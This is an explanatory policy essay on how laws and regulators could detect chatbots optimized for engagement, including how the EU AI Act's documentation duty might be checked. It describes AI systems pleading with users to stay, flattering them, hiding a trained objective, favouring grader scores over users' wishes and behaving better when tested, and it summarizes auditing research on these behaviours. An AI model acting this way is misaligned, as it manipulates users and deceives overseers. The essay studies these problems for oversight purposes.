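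**A technique test** needs the least evidence. Under Adam's Law, a prosecutor could cite the chatbot's claim of loneliness, because a chatbot must not claim to be capable of emotion. The prosecutor could probably also cite its request to stay, because that discourages a break. A transcript proves the chatbot said both. To show that the company's precautions were inadequate, testers could say goodbye to the chatbot 1,000 times and count the replies that contain a plea to stay. If 30 do, a boy who says good night once a day will get about 11 pleas a year. The company may call a 3% rate reasonable, and the court would want to know what the company had tried to reduce it.

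The weakness of such a ban is that the company can find another way to keep a user in the conversation. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the tactic that worked best was hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say. A court might consider this a way of discouraging a break, but a company's lawyers could argue that the chatbot was just finishing a thought.

**An effect test** covers both replies, but one conversation isn't enough to prove a violation, because this boy might have stayed anyway. The evidence has to come from a comparison, such as giving half of users the plea and the other half a plain good night. Suppose the first group stays eight minutes longer on average, and 30% say the next day that they had wanted to leave sooner, compared with 10% of the second group. That would be good evidence that the plea both prolongs conversations and impairs people's choices.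 The law must require proof of both effects, because an interesting answer also prolongs a conversation. A regulator could pay volunteers for a short experiment like this, but only the company can run one on its real users for months.

The old definition of sycophancy in SB 1119 had an effect test, but it wouldn't have covered this plea because it applied only to validating what a user wants, and the boy wanted to go to bed. The first version of SB 243, which banned encouraging increased engagement, would have fit much better.

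A purpose test depends on the company's internal records. If the company labeled every reply that kept a user talking as a success, as Chai did, the labels are strong evidence of its purpose. If the chatbot learned from romance novels to plead with users to stay and nobody noticed, the company had no such purpose, even though a boy kept up by the pleading loses just as much sleep. If the company noticed the pleading, saw that it improved retention and left it in, a judge could reasonably treat that decision as adopting the goal, but the regulator would have to find the meeting notes or test results to prove it.

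A test based on purpose can also allow chatbot behavior that the other tests might prohibit. Suppose the boy has said that he wants to hurt himself, and the chatbot asks him to stay in the conversation until a crisis line answers. The request is right, even though it prolongs the conversation and discourages him from leaving.

| What the chatbot does | Technique test | Effect test | Purpose test |
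|---|---|---|---|
| Pleads, after training that rewarded longer conversations | Violation | Violation if the comparison shows impaired choice | Violation |
| Pleads, having learned it from novels | Violation unless precautions were reasonable | The same | No violation until the company knows and keeps it |
| Hints at one more thing, after training that rewarded longer conversations | Unclear | The same | Violation |
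| Asks a user in crisis to stay until help answers | Needs an exception | Needs an exception | No violation |

A company could defeat a purpose test by keeping poor records, or an effect test by never running the comparison. Adam's Law avoids both problems by relying mainly on what the chatbot says, which a parent can see on a phone. A legislature that also wanted to regulate the goal could require companies to record what each version of a chatbot was rewarded for and which metric decided its release, and let courts presume that engagement was the purpose if those records were missing. The company, which has the evidence, could still prove otherwise.

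## The EU AI Act's question to developers and whether the answer can be checked

California's chatbot law leaves prosecutors to find out what a company rewarded in training. The EU AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose AI models to include "what the model is designed to optimise for" in their technical documentation, according to point 2(b) of *Annex XI*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it. None of the laws described so far requires a chatbot's developer to state its objective so directly. But developers give this answer to a regulator in confidence, and the regulator has to judge whether it is true.

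### Who must answer and who may read it

A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. Under *Article 53* in the European Commission's consolidated text, its provider must keep the documentation up to date and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Providers of open-source models with public weights are exempt, unless the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

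Many systems optimized for engagement fall outside the duty. A model that only ranks videos isn't general-purpose, so the duty doesn't apply to TikTok's feed. Companion apps often adapt another company's model, as Chai did. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a model to keep people chatting takes far less, so the duty generally doesn't apply to companies that adapt a model this way.

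The public gets a summary of the training content, but neither the public nor companies that build products on the model get the developer's answer about the objective. In the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, that answer is meant only for the AI Office and national authorities, who may request only the items they strictly need.

The form is part of a voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Companies that haven't signed must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. A single box on the form covers the objective, training methods, key design choices and assumptions, with a recommended length of 400 words. A neighboring box has 200 words for the reasons behind the main choices.

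The form's sample answer describes a model that first learns to predict the next word and then trains on "a dataset of human preferences" to become more useful and align with human values. A company could give the same answer whether its preferences came from doctors comparing medical answers or from users clicking a thumbs-up button. The form also has a checkbox for "User data" and allows 300 words on how the company obtained, selected and annotated its data. A careful reader might notice the checked box and ask more, but user data can also mean ordinary conversations unrelated to the reward.

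### What the AI Office can do with the answer

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can request the documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, and a company can be fined for a misleading reply (European Commission, *Article 91*). If the information isn't enough, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or to the source code (European Commission, *Article 92*).

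The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical compliance dialogues as the office's "first tool of choice". If dialogue fails, the office can use formal powers, which include ordering a company to restrict or withdraw its model.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of most AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). ChatGPT falls into the first group. The office can inspect these products remotely or on site under a new Article 75a (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*). This helps because memory and reminders are product features, which Annex XI hardly covers. But the inspection power is part of product supervision,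 so the office would probably need to suspect a breach of a product rule, such as the ban on manipulation, and is unlikely to inspect a company just to check one answer on a form.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24 (Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that they concerned security against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. Her list did not include the training objective. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Security was a reasonable priority after several incidents at AI labs that summer, but there is no public sign that the office has tested an answer about objectives yet.

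The Act has a similar but stricter duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their makers must document what the system is designed to optimize for, explain why their performance metrics are appropriate, and keep test logs and reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons" (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV*). Investigators can then question the people who signed. The EU has postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Most ordinary feeds and companion chatbots are not high-risk, so the stricter duty won't apply to them even then.

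### A filing that says "helpfulness"

Suppose a company writes in its form that it trained its assistant on human preferences to make it as helpful as possible. Its reward model actually predicts whether a user will tap thumbs-up. Each month the company trains three versions with that reward, tries them on live users and releases the one with the highest 30-day retention. Last month's results were:

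| Version | Answers rated thumbs-up, out of all rated | Users who said a week later that it had helped | Users still active after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 61% | 40.2% |
| B | 73% | 60% | 41.6% |
| C | 72% | 66% | 39.7% |

The company released version B, although version A did best on what the training rewarded and version C did best on anything a user would call helpfulness. The form mentions only helpfulness, which had the least influence on the result.

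The reward code would show part of this. It defines a good answer, perhaps by labeling each thumbs-up 1 and each thumbs-down 0, and sets how heavily the predicted label is weighted relative to other scores. The data descriptions would show that the labels came from users rather than trained raters. An inspector who read only these would conclude that the company optimizes for approval and would expect it to have released version A.

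To explain why the company chose version B, she needs the experiment logs, which contain the table above, and the launch review, in which managers gave their reasons. Neither is conclusive alone, because analysts log retention for almost every test and managers might have cited B's fewer factual errors in the review. Staff targets can settle the question. If the head of the product had a goal of 41.5% retention for the quarter, and managers noted in the review that only B would meet it, the company will struggle to argue that retention was incidental.

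It is less clear whether the filing broke the law. The company would say that it measures helpfulness by thumbs-up ratings, but this defense is weak because it had a better measure in its survey and overrode it. It could argue more plausibly that Annex XI covers how a company designs a model, and that choosing among three finished models is a business decision. But the annex also requires companies to describe their key design choices and the rationale for them. That arguably includes the choice among versions, though a court might read it more narrowly.

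The Commission can amend the annex as technology develops, and the AI Office could ask more precise questions without waiting for an amendment. It could ask which event counts as a good answer in the reward data, how much weight each reward signal gets, and which metrics the company used to decide on its last few releases. A company could answer in well under 400 words, and it would be much easier to prove a false answer false than a false claim of "helpfulness".

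### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Documents can be false or incomplete, so a regulator would like to determine the objective by examining the model itself. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested how well auditors can do this. They trained a model at Anthropic on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of those biases. The model also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models. Further training taught it not to reveal this goal when asked.

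Four teams then looked for the problem without being told what it was. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They examined the model's odd behavior, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The fourth team could only chat with the model through an API and did not find the objective.

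An API may sometimes be enough, despite this one failure. Marks and colleagues later got useful hints by having the model write the user's side of a conversation, where its training in concealment had less effect. But the three successes relied heavily on the training data, which described the biases in plain English. A company that trains on thumbs-up ratings has only millions of ratings in its data, with no document explaining that the model should flatter people.

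Later work suggests that this difference matters. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues had AI agents investigate the same model. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. Agents are much better now, so they would probably find it more often in a repeat. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) then built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors, and found that models trained on examples of a behavior were harder to audit than models trained on documents describing it. Training on user approval is closer to training on examples.

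Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model tries to give whatever answer its grader will score highly. Normally an outsider can't tell, because a good answer both scores well and satisfies the user. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader rewarded.

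A model like that is worrying if the company grades it on approval, because it may look for ways to win approval that nobody rewarded directly. But the run included no safety training, so the models people use may behave differently. The method also requires retraining the model, which an outside tester with an ordinary account can't do. And it measures how strongly a model tries to satisfy a grader, so an inspector can't use it to find out which grader the company used.

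### Why behavior doesn't identify one objective

Different objectives can produce exactly the same model. Developers often penalize a chatbot during reinforcement learning for drifting too far from its earlier version. If they train it all the way to the optimum, the result follows a simple rule:

P_after(answer) ∝ P_before(answer) · exp(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. An auditor who has both versions of the model can work backward from this to the difference in reward between two answers. Suppose the earlier model warned the woman who wants to sell candles in 80% of its answers and called her plan brilliant in 20%, while the new model does each half the time. The odds of flattery have risen fourfold, so the reward for flattery must have exceeded the reward for the warning by β times the natural logarithm of 4, or about 0.14 if β is 0.1.

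This is useful evidence that training favored flattery, but 0.14 is a difference between total rewards, and different objectives could produce it. In that example, the flattery scored 0.2 lower on the primary signal but had a 0.4 higher chance of a thumbs-up, so a weight of about 0.85 on approval would produce the gap. A reward with no thumbs-up data would produce the same gap if paid raters liked an enthusiastic tone and scored the flattery 0.14 higher. Nobody could tell which company used which reward by talking to their chatbots.

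The launch metric is even harder to recover, because Version B in the invented filing would have the same parameters if the managers had chosen it at random.

### What tests for engagement-seeking can establish

A regulator doesn't always need to know the objective. Behavioral tests can show whether a chatbot puts engagement ahead of what the user wants, if testers choose situations where the two conflict. For example, a test user might ask a question with a complete one-line answer, say she has to leave in five minutes, or ask whether she should talk to a friend about a problem instead of the chatbot.

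Comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts is more informative than judging one alone. Suppose the old version added an unrequested teaser to 12% of 1,000 finished tasks, and the new one adds it to 31%. That gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but it doesn't prove that the company rewarded longer conversations, since a new system prompt might have caused the teasers. It still gives the AI Office a precise question to ask and a good reason to request the experiment logs.

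A test that finds no pleading is harder to interpret. If a chatbot never pleads in 1,000 goodbyes, the true rate in conversations like those is probably below 0.3%, but at 10 million goodbyes a day that could still mean nearly 30,000 pleas. The rate could also be much higher for some people, such as the susceptible 2% of users in Williams and colleagues' experiment. If testers played 1,000 varied characters, only about 20 would resemble those users, and the testers would need to examine those conversations separately.

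Models also sometimes recognize a test and behave better than usual. Testers can reduce this problem by basing their prompts on real conversations, which raises privacy concerns, or by asking volunteers to share their conversations.

### Comparing ways to check the answer

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | How often the product flatters, teases or pleads | The reward, the launch metric and anyone's reasons | Low; at half a cent an answer, 10,000 conversations of 20 answers cost $1,000 |
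| Access to the model | Hidden tendencies and differences between versions | How managers chose the release | Skilled auditors and secure access to the weights |
| Document inspection | The reward, the test results and the stated reasons | Anything unwritten or withheld | Months of expert time, and a risk of leaks |
| Whistleblowers | Intentions, internal names and missing records | Whatever the informant didn't see | Small for the regulator, possibly a career for the informant |
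| Cryptographic proof | That particular data and code produced a particular model | Why the company chose them, and the launch metric | Very heavy computation |

Only document inspection can routinely cover both training and release decisions, so the other methods mostly help the regulator decide where to look and check whether the documents are genuine. Whistleblowers are especially useful for this, as the leak that helped the FTC's case against Amazon showed. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched its own whistleblower tool. The AI Act also extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. An engineer could tell the office that "helpfulness" is the name of a thumbs-up score, which the office might otherwise take months to discover.

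Cryptography could in principle remove the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) built such a proof for an image model with 10 million parameters in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take over 100 days, and the model Chai adapted in 2023 was 600 times as large. Faster methods will help, but even a perfect proof that the company in the example used its thumbs-up data correctly would not show why it released version B.

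A much cheaper option is for companies to deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the reward code, data and test results with the regulator on the day of each release. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the files, but if the regulator later asks to see them, it can check that nobody has altered them since. A company could still submit a fingerprint of false files, but it would have to plan the deception before anyone was investigating.

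### Trade secrets and missing records

Companies will object that their reward code is a trade secret. It may well be one, and that is a good reason not to publish it, but the AI Office should still be able to see it. Article 53 expressly includes trade secrets in the information that authorities may obtain, and requires authorities to keep that information confidential. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) argues that a company should have to justify its claim of secrecy, and that an authority should decide how much to disclose. The paper relies partly on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, in which the EU's Court of Justice rejected blanket claims of trade secrecy under data protection law and required a case-by-case review. A court might not apply the same reasoning to the AI Act, which is a different law, but the reasoning suits this problem well. The public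 could learn that a company trains on thumbs-up ratings without learning how much weight the ratings carry or seeing the code.

The practical worry is that reward code could leak, because a regulator that held every major developer's code would be an attractive target for spies. Inspectors could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive files on each developer's own computers and taking away only their notes.

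Hidden records are easier for regulators to deal with than records that were never made. If launch reviews and staff targets become evidence, lawyers will advise managers to discuss user retention by phone so that there is no written record. Failing to draw up the documentation the Act requires is a breach, but the Act doesn't clearly require the provider of a general-purpose model to keep minutes of a launch meeting.

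But some records are much harder to avoid creating. A company can't train on thumbs-up ratings without code that reads them, and it can't choose versions by retention without measuring it. So even if nobody wrote down why a version was chosen, an inspector can search the logs for the pattern described earlier, in which managers keep choosing retention over users' reports of being helped. A year of releases could be enough to reveal it. If a company picked at random from three candidates each month, it would have only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of releasing the candidate with the best retention in at least 10 months out of 12.

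The AI Office would need a full year of results for every candidate, including those the company rejected, because results for only the chosen candidates would not show the pattern in the company's choices. Extending Annex IV's requirement for signed test reports to large general-purpose models would give the Office most of these results, and would cost little for companies that already run the tests.
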